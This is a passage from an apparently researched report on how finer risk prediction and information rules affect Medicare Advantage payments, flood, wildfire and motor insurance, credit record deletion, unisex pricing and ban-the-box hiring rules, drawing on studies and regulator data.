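The official estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress. Its method also begins with people who leave traditional Medicare, then extends the result to members who were never in it. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) tested that extension using plans' own records of care, priced at traditional Medicare's rates. It found that favorable selection, meaning that members cost less than the payment formula predicts, was weaker among members who had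 not moved from traditional Medicare, particularly at younger ages.

| Estimate | Years | Extra payment due to selection |
|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | 2020 | 14.4% |
| Bozzi and colleagues, repeating MedPAC's method | 2020–2022 | 8.2–8.8% |
| Bozzi and colleagues, their own method | 2020–2022 | 4.9–5.8% |
| MedPAC | 2026 (projected) | about 11% |

The first figure is a share of payments to plans, while the others measure the excess over traditional Medicare's costs, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Bozzi and colleagues work for Humana, an insurer that sells these plans and benefits from low estimates of overpayment. The records they used can also miss services, which would make members' care look cheaper than it is, and plans' limits on care affect the result too. Even their figure implies a sizeable overpayment.

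### Recording more diagnoses

The 2004 formula also let plans raise their payments without changing who joined, because each extra diagnosis could raise a member's score. The old formula used traits such as age and sex, which plans could do little about. For the same patient, a doctor in traditional Medicare might record "diabetes" where a plan records "diabetes with complications". Plans find more diagnoses by sending staff to assess members at home and by reviewing old medical charts.

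Some of these diagnoses are fraudulent, but the payments can be wrong even if every diagnosis is true. Suppose 100 people have diabetes. Doctors in traditional Medicare record it for the 50 sicker people, who cost $12,000 each, but not for the 50 milder cases, who cost $8,000 each. A formula based on their records would pay $12,000 for each person diagnosed with diabetes. A private plan that examines everyone thoroughly will record all 100 cases and receive $1.2 million for people whose care would cost traditional Medicare $1 million. The plan's payments are less accurate because its records are more accurate than those of the traditional doctors.

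MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that members of private plans had risk scores about 14 percent higher in 2024 than similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires the government to cut plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent to allow for this, and the government has never cut them by more. The gap exceeded 20 percent in eight organisations, while 16 percent of members were in plans that recorded too few extra diagnoses to justify even the minimum cut.

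Insurers dispute the size of the problem. Buck (2026), in a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for private plans, cited an analysis that put the difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The analysis was by leaders of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The insurers' association AHIP (2025) argued that CMS effectively rebutted MedPAC by keeping the cut at the legal minimum for 2026.

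### A formula that uses less information

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a version of the formula known as V28. It dropped conditions such as malnutrition and angina, which private plans recorded far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did. It also limited the extra payment for recording diabetes or heart failure with complications. These changes made the formula more robust to distortion by plans' own record-keeping.

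Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied the old version of the formula and the new one, V28, to the same diagnoses from 2021. Average scores were 5.8 percent lower under V28. Scores fell by 18 percent at the insurer SCAN but hardly changed at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Plans that had recorded diagnoses most intensively generally lost the most, as intended.

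MedPAC credits V28 with much of a recent fall in overpayment. In 2025 it projected that Medicare would pay 20 percent more for people in private plans than traditional Medicare would have spent on them. For 2026 it projects 14 percent, or $76 billion. Selection accounts for $57 billion of this and intensive recording for $22 billion, while other factors reduce the total by about $3 billion. V28 addressed intensive recording, the smaller problem, and the gap may widen again because, as Fiedler notes in a comment letter to CMS (2026), the difference in recording has tended to grow whenever policy stays the same.

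For 2027, CMS will stop counting most diagnoses that appear only in a chart review, with no link to a visit or treatment, according to its *CY 2027 Rate Announcement*. But it shelved a plan to refit the formula to newer data, and will keep one based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, according to Becker's, a health industry news outlet. The proposed package had drawn nearly 47,000 comments. The healthcare finance association HFMA reports that the newer data would have lowered payments by an estimated 2.2 percentage points, so insurers benefited from CMS's decision to keep the older formula.

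Glazer and McGuire, whose work Brown and colleagues cite, argue that the government should set the payments for each diagnosis based on the incentives the payments create, not how well they predict costs. V28 moved in this direction by leaving out information that plans could manipulate.

### Who pays

An overpayment is a transfer, so its harm depends on who pays and who receives the money. MedPAC reports that plans will receive an average of $2,660 per member in 2026 for extra benefits such as dental care and lower charges, with about a tenth of that covering administration and profit. Taxpayers and Medicare members bear the cost. The higher payments add about $175 a year to each Medicare member's premium, including for people in traditional Medicare, who don't get the extra benefits.

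Those people are on average sicker than their scores suggest, so the money tends to flow from the sick to the healthy. The 2011 working paper made this point and added that private plans offered perks for healthy people but covered serious illness less generously than traditional Medicare. The published paper found little or no improvement in members' satisfaction or quality of care after 2004, and cited research suggesting that advertising absorbed much of the extra money. Money spent on advertising that only moves people between insurers is a loss to society as well as a transfer.

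There is fairly good evidence that the more accurate formula shifted selection from traits it measured to traits it didn't, at least in the first years. The evidence that it raised total overpayment is much weaker. The published study finds at most a small increase, and the larger study finds a marked fall in selection. The big overpayments of the 2020s don't show whether the formula raised the total, because the programme has grown to about 35 million members and nobody knows what Medicare would be paying for them under a formula that ignored illness.

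## Flood, wildfire and motor insurance: what finer pricing did

Medicare's formula set what the government paid insurers, whereas finer prediction in home and car insurance directly changes customers' bills. That makes it easier to see who pays more, who gives up cover and who takes more care. Congress demanded accuracy in American flood insurance, but elsewhere the pressure came mostly from competition. The predictions come mainly from ordinary statistics and simulations of floods and fires, not AI.

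### American flood insurance

Most American home policies exclude floods, so the federal government sells flood cover through the National Flood Insurance Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. For decades FEMA sorted houses into broad flood zones and charged many older houses far less than their expected losses.

In 2012 Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act to make flood insurance rates match risk. The Act phased out many subsidies. Rates for second homes and businesses rose by 25 percent a year, and anyone who bought a subsidised house had to pay the full rate at once. The Act also required FEMA to stop letting owners keep an old rate after a new map put them in a riskier zone. Coastal owners protested that the new bills made their houses unaffordable and hard to sell. In 2014 Congress cancelled the immediate increase for buyers, let owners keep their old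 zone rates and capped most increases at 18 percent a year.

In October 2021 FEMA began pricing each property individually, using simulated floods, past claims, distance from water and the cost of rebuilding. It expected 23 percent of policyholders to pay less immediately, 66 percent to pay up to $10 a month more and 11 percent to face larger rises. The old rates ignored rebuilding costs, so owners of cheap houses helped pay for repairs to expensive ones. To that extent, more accurate pricing removed a subsidy from poorer to richer households.

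*Flood Insurance* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the new method matched premiums to risk much better. About a third of policyholders already paid their full-risk premium, many of them after a reduction. The median premium was $689 in December 2022 and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. Premiums would have to rise by more than 300 percent for 9 percent of policyholders, many of them on the Gulf Coast.

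The 18 percent cap spreads these increases out. A $689 premium takes four annual increases to reach $1,288, and one that has to quadruple takes nine. GAO estimated that 95 percent of policies would not reach full-risk rates until 2037, and that the program would collect $27 billion too little in the meantime. It also found that the cap helps people who don't need help and doesn't reach some who do, and asked Congress to consider replacing it with aid based on income. Troy Carter, a Louisiana congressman, objected that GAO had treated FEMA's method as the only way to calculate risk, according to The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*.

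The case for accuracy is strong here because the old prices also did harm. Subsidised cover made it cheaper to build and stay in places that flood, and it hid the danger from buyers, who might see a premium of $1,000 instead of $6,000. It also moved part of the cost of floods from property owners to taxpayers. GAO told Congress in March 2026 that FEMA had borrowed about $38.5 billion from the Treasury since 2005.

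*Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) cites work by Jacob Fabian suggesting that the pricing reforms steer development away from dangerous places. It also cautions that FEMA raised the average premium and widened the differences between premiums at the same time, so for most of the flood evidence researchers have struggled to separate the effect of higher prices from the effect of finer ones.

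The same problem applies to the number of policies. The program had about 5.7 million in 2009, about 5 million when the new method began and about 4.7 million two years later. The decline started long before the new method, so the method can explain at most part of the recent fall. In InsuranceNewsNet's *FEMA's Risk Rating 2.0 is reshaping flood insurance*, a researcher who worked on a study of flood cover since 2021 argues that a growing number of households are going without cover because they can't afford it.

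Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, found that fewer than 60 percent of homeowners in high-risk flood zones bought flood insurance, although subsidised premiums were only two-thirds of the cost of insuring them. She used the premium changes that followed Congress's reforms to test whether owners were buying because of private knowledge of their risk. She found instead that their choices followed differences in how well their houses could withstand a flood, which insurers can also see.

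This weakens the argument that finer pricing keeps low-risk people in the pool, because the owners knew no more about their risk than the insurer did. It also suggests that owners underestimate their flood risk. If four in ten refuse cover at a one-third discount, more will probably refuse it at full price, and a family without cover bears the whole loss from a flood. A complete count of harm has to weigh these losses against the harm from the building that the old subsidy encouraged. Nobody has yet done that convincingly for the 2021 method.

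### British flood cover

British home insurers included flood cover as a standard part of the policy. Under an agreement with the government, they kept offering it to most existing customers in return for public spending on flood defences. Households on high ground paid a little more than their risk warranted, which subsidised households by rivers without any law requiring it.

This arrangement worked while insurers knew little about individual houses. Better flood maps let them estimate risk by postcode and then by address, so they could charge less for a house on a hill and more for one by a river. New insurers had not signed the agreement and could choose to cover only safe homes, which left the older firms with a growing share of the costly ones. Insurers used the maps because competition made it expensive to ignore them, not because a regulator had asked for more accuracy.

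Severe floods in 2007 were also a cause. They led to claims of about £3 billion and would have raised prices in risky areas even with the old maps. The agreement ran out in 2013, and the insurers did not want to renew it.

Flood Re replaced it in April 2016. A household still buys its policy from an ordinary insurer, which can pass the flood risk to Flood Re for a fixed price that depends on the home's property-tax band. A levy on all home insurers, initially £180 million a year, pays for the shortfall. When ministers designed the scheme, they estimated the levy at about £10.50 per household policy, roughly what the informal subsidy had already cost.

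According to Flood Re, only 9 percent of households with past flood claims could get quotes from two or more insurers before the scheme began. By late 2017 all of them could, and 93 percent could get quotes from at least five. Insurers kept their precise maps and used them to decide which homes' flood risk to pass to Flood Re, so precise prediction no longer determined who could get affordable cover. In economic models of risk classification, the people who gain from finer sorting could in principle compensate those who lose, and in this case a law required them to.

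Flood Re excludes businesses, and it excludes homes built since 2009 to avoid encouraging building on flood plains. Because the price of cover under the scheme barely depends on a home's flood risk, owners have little reason to protect their homes, though insurers can now offer up to £10,000 extra after a flood for repairs that make the house more resistant. The scheme is due to close in 2039, when prices are supposed to reflect risk. Unless flood defences have improved a great deal by then, the households it protects will face the premiums they would have faced in 2016 if insurers had priced from the maps.

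### Wildfire cover in California

In California, insurers competing for customers have divided homeowners more and more finely by wildfire risk. In 2012, no large insurer in the state's ordinary market used an outside company's wildfire ratings. By 2019, firms with some form of wildfire rating covered about 68 percent of the market. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the prices that six large insurers would have charged for 100,000 houses in 2021, using the pricing formulas that the state makes insurers publish. It compares these prices with each house's expected wildfire loss, estimated by a commercial catastrophe model that simulates thousands of possible fire years.

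AAA of Southern California put houses into 19 wildfire classes based on postal areas, while State Farm, the largest insurer, used about 12,000, one for each square kilometre where it needed a rate. State Farm's classes explained 82 percent of the variation in expected losses and AAA's explained 16 percent. Average prices were similar across insurers, but the gap between the lowest and highest offers for the same house averaged almost $1,500 a year.

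An insurer with coarse risk classes tends to win the customers it has underpriced, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a district has equal numbers of houses with expected losses of $100 and $500 a year, and every insurer charges $300. One insurer buys a model that can distinguish the two groups and offers to insure the safer houses for $299. Its rivals keep only the riskier houses, lose $200 on each, and have to charge $500 or stop selling there. The better-informed insurer can then charge owners of the safer houses almost $500. Everybody pays about $500, although expected losses have not changed. If a second insurer buys the model, the two compete for the safer houses and push their price down towards $100.

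Boomhower and colleagues found prices that fit this account. They calculated that an extra dollar of expected wildfire loss should cost an insurer at most about $1.18, because it also has to hold capital for bad years. For each extra dollar of expected loss, State Farm's prices rose by close to that amount, USAA's by $2.17 and Liberty Mutual's by $2.46. Allstate and Nationwide charged high-risk classes roughly what the riskiest tenth of houses in each class would cost, and they refused new policies to most houses with a wildfire score above 30 on a scale from 5 to 100.

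In a simulated contest with State Farm, the houses that Allstate won had expected losses about 50 percent higher than houses that looked identical in Allstate's system but went to State Farm. The simulation assumes that everyone takes the cheapest offer, but few Californians switch insurer, and the difference shrinks when the simulation allows for that. Boomhower and colleagues could not see which company insured which house, so the evidence for the winner's curse is indirect.

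The harm here arises when only some insurers can price risk accurately. One model predicts that average prices rise when one large firm gets better information, and that they fall in most cases when its rivals get some of it too. A rule that gave every insurer good risk data could therefore make cover cheaper and easier to find. A rule that only ordered insurers to be accurate might have the opposite effect, because a leading wildfire model costs millions of dollars a year to license, and a small insurer might leave the state instead.

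Finer classification explains only part of the rise in Californian homeowners' premiums, which grew 23 percent after inflation between 2017 and 2022. The fires of 2017 and 2018 had also wiped out several years of insurers' profits, and building costs rose. Keys and Mulder (2024) found that the price of bearing catastrophe risk had risen in world capital markets, which made premiums climb faster in dangerous places. They also estimated that higher premiums cut house-price growth by more than $40,000 in the most exposed postal areas. Whoever owns a house when accurate pricing begins therefore bears much of its cost, because later buyers pay less for the house.

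To isolate the effect of finer classes, Boomhower and Fowlie simulated a market of 2.7 million Californian houses in which insurers collect the same total for wildfire risk but divide it among more and more classes. The table compares the resulting yearly wildfire premiums with those under a single statewide price per dollar of rebuilding cost.

| Number of price classes | Change at the median | Change at the 95th percentile | Change at the 99th percentile |
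|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (counties) | −$81 | +$580 | +$1,285 |
| 362 (postal areas) | −$128 | +$709 | +$1,605 |
| 4,955 (neighbourhoods) | −$172 | +$843 | +$2,001 |
| 12,290 (1 km squares) | −$178 | +$859 | +$2,196 |

Most households gain a little from finer pricing at the expense of a small minority, which is somewhat poorer than average. Per dollar of rebuilding cost, households in the top 10% of national incomes face about half the wildfire risk of those in the bottom 40%. With finer pricing, the richest households save about $100 a year on average, while poorer ones pay about $10 more.

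Few owners can drop out of home insurance, because mortgage lenders require it, and few know their fire risk better than an insurer does. The case for finer pricing therefore rests mainly on getting owners to take precautions. An owner who would save enough on premiums may replace wood mulch and wooden fencing close to the house with materials that don't burn. Boomhower and Fowlie estimated that replacing one statewide price with a price for each one-kilometre square would cut expected losses from $21.1 billion to $17.8 billion and would require $1.7 billion of work on houses.

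That is a net gain of $1.6 billion. The figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every owner understands the saving and acts on it, and that insurers fully reward the work. It does, however, leave out the benefit to neighbours when a house doesn't catch fire. Even with that gain, 84 percent of the expected losses remain. Boomhower and Fowlie put no money value on the protection owners lose against being placed in an expensive class, so their figures can't show whether finer pricing is worthwhile overall. In an interview with Insurance Business, Boomhower argued that pricing each house individually strengthens the incentive to replace a roof or clear vegetation, but has a real downside. *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling* (Green, 2026) identifies that downside as weaker pooling.

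California's rules used to treat these two effects separately. Insurers could use catastrophe models to set higher premiums for some houses than for others, but not to justify collecting more in total. For that they had to use an average of at least 20 years of past catastrophe claims. Many also asked for increases of no more than 6.9 percent, since anything larger could trigger a costly public hearing. Boomhower and colleagues argue that limits like these drive out less-informed insurers, which need to charge more to offset the winner's curse.

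The state has since changed its rules. Regulations from 2022 require insurers to give discounts for fire precautions, tell owners their wildfire scores and let them appeal. Since January 2025, insurers have also been able to use catastrophe models to set their overall rates, provided that state reviewers examine the models. In return, large insurers must commit to selling more policies in the riskiest areas, generally until their market share there reaches 85 percent of their statewide share. The department finished its first reviews of wildfire models in 2025, and insurers began to file rates based on them. It is too early to separate the effect of the 2025 rules from that of the Los Angeles fires, which destroyed thousands of homes in the month the rules took effect.

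### Monitored driving

Car insurers can let drivers prove that they are safe. In the first large American programme of this kind, drivers could choose to have a device in the car record how they drove, and the insurer used the data to adjust their later premiums. No law or regulator required the programme. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies it using the records of more than a million customers and the prices of competing insurers.

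Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. The volunteers also became 30 percent safer while the device was on, so a group that would have had 100 accidents had about 70. Researchers observed this gain in real behaviour, unlike any gain in the wildfire simulation. A model that only sorted drivers more accurately would have moved money between them without preventing any accidents.

Jin and Vasserman then modelled the market without the programme and estimated that it had brought large gains in both profit and welfare. Volunteers' premiums fell, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). In the model, the remaining drivers didn't pay more, because many safe drivers disliked monitoring or didn't bother with it, and by staying in the ordinary pool they kept its price down.

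That result depends on low take-up. If most drivers accepted monitoring, people who refused it to protect their privacy would probably pay more. The welfare estimate also comes from the early years of one insurer's programme.

Jin and Vasserman found that requiring the insurer to share its monitoring data with rivals would have reduced consumer welfare. The insurer offered large discounts to drivers who volunteered for monitoring, which it could afford only because it alone could use the results afterwards. If it had had to share the data, it would have offered smaller discounts and monitored fewer drivers. Sharing helps in the wildfire model because the risk information already exists and only some insurers have it. Driving data, however, exist only if an insurer persuades people to be monitored, and a sharing rule can remove its reason to do so.

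### Loyal customers in Britain

Insurers can use the same customer records for price discrimination. They can estimate a driver's accident risk to work out what she costs to insure, and how likely she is to renew after a price rise to work out how much more than that they can charge her.

British insurers attracted new customers with cheap deals and then raised the price each year for those who stayed, a practice called price walking. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), their regulator, found that most firms used complex techniques to identify the people least likely to switch. In an interim report, described in Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*, the FCA estimated that about six million customers could save £1.2 billion a year, or £200 each, if they paid the average price for their risk.

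The pricing moved money from loyal customers to people who shopped around. It also led customers to spend time switching just to avoid price increases, and insurers to spend money replacing them. Here, more accurate prediction raised costs across the whole market without preventing any loss.

On 1 January 2022 the FCA banned insurers from charging a renewing home or motor customer more than an equivalent new customer would pay. The FCA's economists reviewed the results in Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. The table gives average yearly prices.

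| | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between what existing and new customers pay fell from £95 to £49, mostly because new customers lost their cheap deals. In motor insurance, the ban appears to have widened the gap. New customers used to pay £21 more than existing ones and now pay £109 more. Existing customers are much safer drivers on average, but price walking had cancelled nearly all the discount their record deserved. By stopping insurers from pricing on loyalty, the FCA brought motor premiums closer to expected claims, which made them more accurate in the actuarial sense.

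Inflation pushed up the cost of repairs in the same years, so these averages don't show what the ban did to prices overall. To separate the ban's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies in which insurers had practised price walking with groups in which they hadn't. Prices in the two sets of groups had moved in parallel before the ban. Afterwards, motor prices fell by £6.63 a policy relative to the comparison group, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years this would save drivers about £1.6 billion, though the figure could be anywhere from £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion.

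A fall of £6.63 is little more than 1 percent of the average premium. Chan and colleagues found no significant effect on home prices, and cannot tell whether there was no effect or their method missed it. The period before the ban also included the Covid lockdowns, when people drove less. The evidence that the ban changed who pays what is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lowered average premiums.

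Insurers may also have protected their margins by selling worse policies. After the ban, motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves, but cover limits rose, average claim payments held steady and core policies kept as many features as before. Chan and colleagues called the overall effect on quality inconclusive. The consumer group Fairer Finance disputes this, arguing that the ban sped up the spread of stripped-down policies. It cites research in the FCA's own paper which found that the number of "essentials" policies had tripled. Both findings can be true, because an insurer can leave its standard policy unchanged and sell more people one with less cover.

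## Rules that removed information: what happened when prediction got worse

If better prediction harms people by sorting them more finely, removing information should undo some of that harm. Lawmakers have often tried this. By 2007, more than 90 percent of the countries with credit bureaus had provisions that erased defaults after a set time. Courts and legislatures have also barred insurers from using a customer's sex and employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Several natural experiments found that these rules hurt people who resembled the intended beneficiaries. This evidence concerns credit files, insurance prices and job applications, not AI systems.

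### Chile's clean slate

In February 2012, Chile's Congress made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone who had less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in missed payments at the end of 2011. The law covered 2.8 million people, roughly 21 percent of adults. According to press reports, it was meant to help people pushed into debt by the 2010 earthquake. Lenders checking bureau files could no longer tell these people from those with no defaults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, which their regulator recorded separately, but not unpaid store cards, bounced cheques or utility bills.

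Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, had the records of every bank borrower in the country, including the defaults that banks could no longer see. (Earlier drafts were titled *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*.) They predicted each person's chance of a new bank default twice, once with the deleted records and once without them, using a random forest, the machine-learning method used in the American mortgage study. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the law changed what a bank could know about that person. They trained the models on data from 2009 to keep the law's effects out of this measure.

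Without the deleted records, predicted risk rose for 89 percent of people with no defaults and fell for 95 percent of those with defaults. Liberman and colleagues then sorted borrowers by how much their predicted risk changed and compared their new borrowing over the next six months.

| Change in predicted default | Share of borrowers | Change in new borrowing | Average change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
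| Rose by at least 15% | 53% | −6.4% | −14,000 pesos ($28) |
| Changed by less than 15% | 32% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Fell by at least 15% | 16% | +11.8% | +17,000 pesos ($34) |

The estimates assume that the law did not affect the middle group. To test this, Liberman and colleagues compared people in that group with defaults just below and just above the 2.5 million peso limit. Borrowing changed by about the same amount for both, although only those below the limit had their records deleted.

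Borrowing changed more for the people who gained than for those who lost, but the losers outnumbered the gainers by 2.1 million to 608,000 and had borrowed more to begin with. Total new borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5 percent, or about $40 million in six months. Simply comparing defaulters with non-defaulters would have hidden this decline. Borrowing by defaulters rose 46 percent relative to non-defaulters, but part of that gap opened because non-defaulters borrowed less.

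Interest rates moved in the direction the theory predicts. The median rate on small consumer loans rose from 26 percent to about 31 percent after the deletion, while rates on large loans did not change.

The largest increases in predicted risk went to poorer people with clean records and short borrowing histories, because without the deleted file they looked most like defaulters. In an earlier draft, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) found that among people whose predicted risk rose, borrowing fell by 9.2 percent for those of lower socioeconomic status and by 6.1 percent for those of higher status. Poorer defaulters also gained more than richer ones, but overall the law, which was supposed to help people in financial trouble, reduced borrowing by lower-income people by 4.2 percent, a larger proportional drop than among richer people.

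Some loans do more harm than good, so a fall in borrowing is not necessarily a loss. Liberman and colleagues therefore estimated surplus, the amount by which a loan's value to the borrower exceeds the cost of providing it. In their model, lenders break even and charge each group its expected default cost. Before the deletion, that cost was 2.9 percent for the safer group and 6.9 percent for the riskier one. Afterwards both paid 3.5 percent. Some safe borrowers gave up loans worth more than they cost to provide, and some risky borrowers took loans worth less than that. The model implies that the surplus lost to adverse selection rose by 66 percent.

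That figure is less solid than the fall in borrowing. It measures growth in a loss that may have been small, and the data contain no interest rates for individual loans. The estimated loss also shrinks if lenders were charging well above cost, especially to risky borrowers, because those borrowers must then have valued credit more than the model assumes. With markups of 50 percent for safe borrowers and 100 percent for risky ones, the gains and losses from the deletion cancel out. The estimate also leaves out any benefits outside the credit market, such as protection against being shut out of borrowing after one bad year. Liberman and colleagues describe it as the cost of providing such benefits.

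### Why people with cleared records gained elsewhere

Studies of individual borrowers usually find that clearing a record helps the borrower. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, studied American car loans after credit bureaus removed old bankruptcies from borrowers' files, as the law requires after a fixed number of years. These borrowers' credit scores rose by 17 points, and interest rates on their new loans fell by about 0.23 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the removals transfer about $19 million a year to formerly bankrupt borrowers and reduce total surplus by about $598,000, or 3 cents for each dollar transferred.

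The difference from Chile comes partly from scale. Suppose a group of borrowers look alike except that some have defaulted before. Those borrowers have a 14 percent risk of defaulting again, while the others have a 4 percent risk of default. If the record of past defaults disappears, lenders can estimate only the group's average risk.

| Share of the group with a deleted default | Risk lenders see afterwards | Change for people with the default | Change for everyone else |
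|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | −9.9 points | +0.1 points |
| 10% | 5% | −9 points | +1 point |
| 30% | 7% | −7 points | +3 points |

When few people have the record, the beneficiaries gain a great deal and nobody else notices, but when many do, as in Chile, the cost to others is substantial. Surplus is even more sensitive, because the loss from mispriced loans grows roughly with the square of the price change, while the transfer grows in proportion to it. A price rise ten times as large therefore causes about a hundred times the loss per person. Jansen and colleagues also leave adverse selection out of their main model because they found little sign of it among car buyers, whereas in the Chilean model it causes the loss.

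A larger American deletion falls between these cases. In a 2015 settlement with a group of state attorneys general, the three national credit bureaus agreed to make their records more accurate. As a result, in July 2017 they removed every civil judgment and about half of all tax liens (government claims on the property of people who owe tax). The company behind the FICO score had predicted a "modest decline in risk prediction". The demand for accurate records thus made credit scores slightly worse at predicting default, so accurate records and accurate predictions can conflict.

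Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, followed people with credit scores of 700 or below, of whom 11.8 percent had one of these records. Removing the record raised the share with a credit card by 2.3 percentage points, from 48.4 percent, and the share with a car loan by 1.3 points, from 31.4 percent. Another version of the paper gives smaller gains of 1.2 and 0.5 points.

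Fulford and Nagypál then looked at people who had no such record. Where the records were common, a clean file had been a useful sign of reliability, and the purge removed that sign. Credit shifted from people with clean files in those places and score bands towards people in places and score bands where the records were rare. Since the records were most common among people with low scores, credit moved in relative terms from lower-score to higher-score borrowers. Total credit did not change substantially.

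When Sweden shortened the time that bad records stayed on file, credit became tighter for people with any given score, but access to credit rose overall, according to research by Marieke Bos and Leonard Nakamura that Fulford and Nagypál summarise. Deletion reduced lending in Chile, left it about the same in the United States and increased it in Sweden. The people whose records disappeared gained in all three countries, so a study that follows only them can't settle whether a deletion did good.

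### Insurance prices without sex

European Union law had long barred insurers from letting sex affect premiums, but it allowed member states to make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a real risk factor. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012, so even accurate data would no longer give insurers the right to base premiums on sex.

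The ruling mattered most to young drivers. Before it, British men paid an average of £728 for comprehensive car insurance and women £655, according to figures from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011). Among 17- to 20-year-olds, men paid £2,976 and women £1,694, because young men had many more accidents, and costlier ones.

Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reports quotes from the comparison site MoneySupermarket for the first weeks. Premiums for women aged 17 to 19 rose by 22.1 percent, or £231 on average, while premiums for men of the same age fell by 11.2 percent, or £184. These figures imply that the gap shrank from about £600 to about £180. Typical premiums for older women didn't rise. The British government had expected a larger effect, forecasting that women would pay over £900 million a year more in total, according to Pinsent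 Masons' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*.

Later comparisons are harder to interpret. Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2014), in *Surprising Selection Effects in the UK Car Insurance Market*, collected quotes in June 2012 and June 2013 and found lower premiums in the second year. But in April 2013 the government had also changed the law on injury claims to cut legal costs and fraud, so the fall may be unrelated to the court ruling. The quotes also showed that many insurers charged more for basic third-party cover than for a comprehensive policy that included it. Prices in this market did not follow the neat patterns that economic models assume, before or after the ruling.

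Insurers could still use facts correlated with sex if they were risk factors in their own right. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, warned that charging builders more could count as indirect discrimination, since most builders are men, and that using something like shoe size to stand in for sex would be unlawful. An index of British premiums suggested that insurers were putting more weight on other factors, including occupation. The rating agency Fitch replied that a person's job gives some indication of how they drive, as reported in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*.

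In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) used a German insurer's 2011 prices to measure how far such substitutes could replace sex in pricing. Suppose men cost €60 a year more to insure than women with the same car, and men tend to drive more powerful cars. If an insurer drops sex from its formula, engine power will seem to matter more, because it picks up part of the €60. Men then pay some of the old difference through higher premiums for powerful cars, and so do women who drive them.

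The alternative is to estimate the formula with sex included, so that engine power reflects only its own effect, and then charge everyone the average of the male and female prices. Aseervatham and colleagues compared the two methods. For most ages the results were close, so dropping sex nearly removed its influence. For young and old drivers, substitutes restored part of it, most of all for young women. But the neutral method requires insurers to keep recording each customer's sex, and its predictions are less accurate than those made by dropping sex. A rule that rewarded accuracy would therefore push insurers towards dropping sex, even though substitutes then restore part of its influence.

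Aseervatham and colleagues also cite industry research that found unisex premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the average of the old male and female premiums, perhaps because insurers were unsure who their customers would be. That would be a loss to drivers as a whole. The British figures mostly show a transfer from young women to young men. They can't show whether cheaper cover put more young men, the most dangerous drivers, on the road.

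MoneySavingExpert (2011) explained that men stood to lose and women to gain on annuities, which turn pension savings into an income for life. Suppose a man and a woman each have €100,000, he will live 20 more years and she 25, and interest is zero. Separate prices give him €5,000 a year and her €4,000. A single price gives both €4,444 a year, which moves about €11,100 from him to her over their lifetimes.

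Insurers can reduce this transfer without asking customers their sex. If they also sell a policy that pays more at first and less later, people who expect to die sooner will tend to choose it, and more of them will be men. The economists Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild modelled this in 2009 for Britain, where retirees then had to turn much of their pension savings into an annuity but could choose the type. They estimated that offering a choice of policies could halve the transfer from men to women, compared with making everyone buy the same one.

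Removing sex from predictions can disadvantage women, as the car premiums show. Liberman and colleagues simulated the same change for Chilean lenders, and 98 percent of the people whose predicted risk rose noticeably were women. Most borrowers were hardly affected. Total borrowing barely changed because some men's gains offset these women's losses.

### Job applications without records

Many American states and cities have "ban the box" rules, which keep the box asking about criminal convictions off job application forms. Employers can usually still ask later, after an interview or a job offer. The rules are meant to get people with records past the first stage of hiring.

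The main worry is statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who lacks information about a person judges them by their group's average. Suppose 100 men from each of two groups apply for jobs. Thirty in Group A and ten in Group B have a criminal record, and an employer will interview anyone whose chance of having a record is below 20 percent.

| | Employer can ask | Employer can't ask |
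|---|---|---|
| Group A, no record (70 men) | 70 interviews | 0 |
| Group A, record (30 men) | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, no record (90 men) | 90 interviews | 90 interviews |
| Group B, record (10 men) | 0 | 10 interviews |

The ban helps ten men with records, all in Group B, but causes 70 men without records to lose their interviews. If the groups are racial, the employer's behaviour is also illegal but hard to detect.

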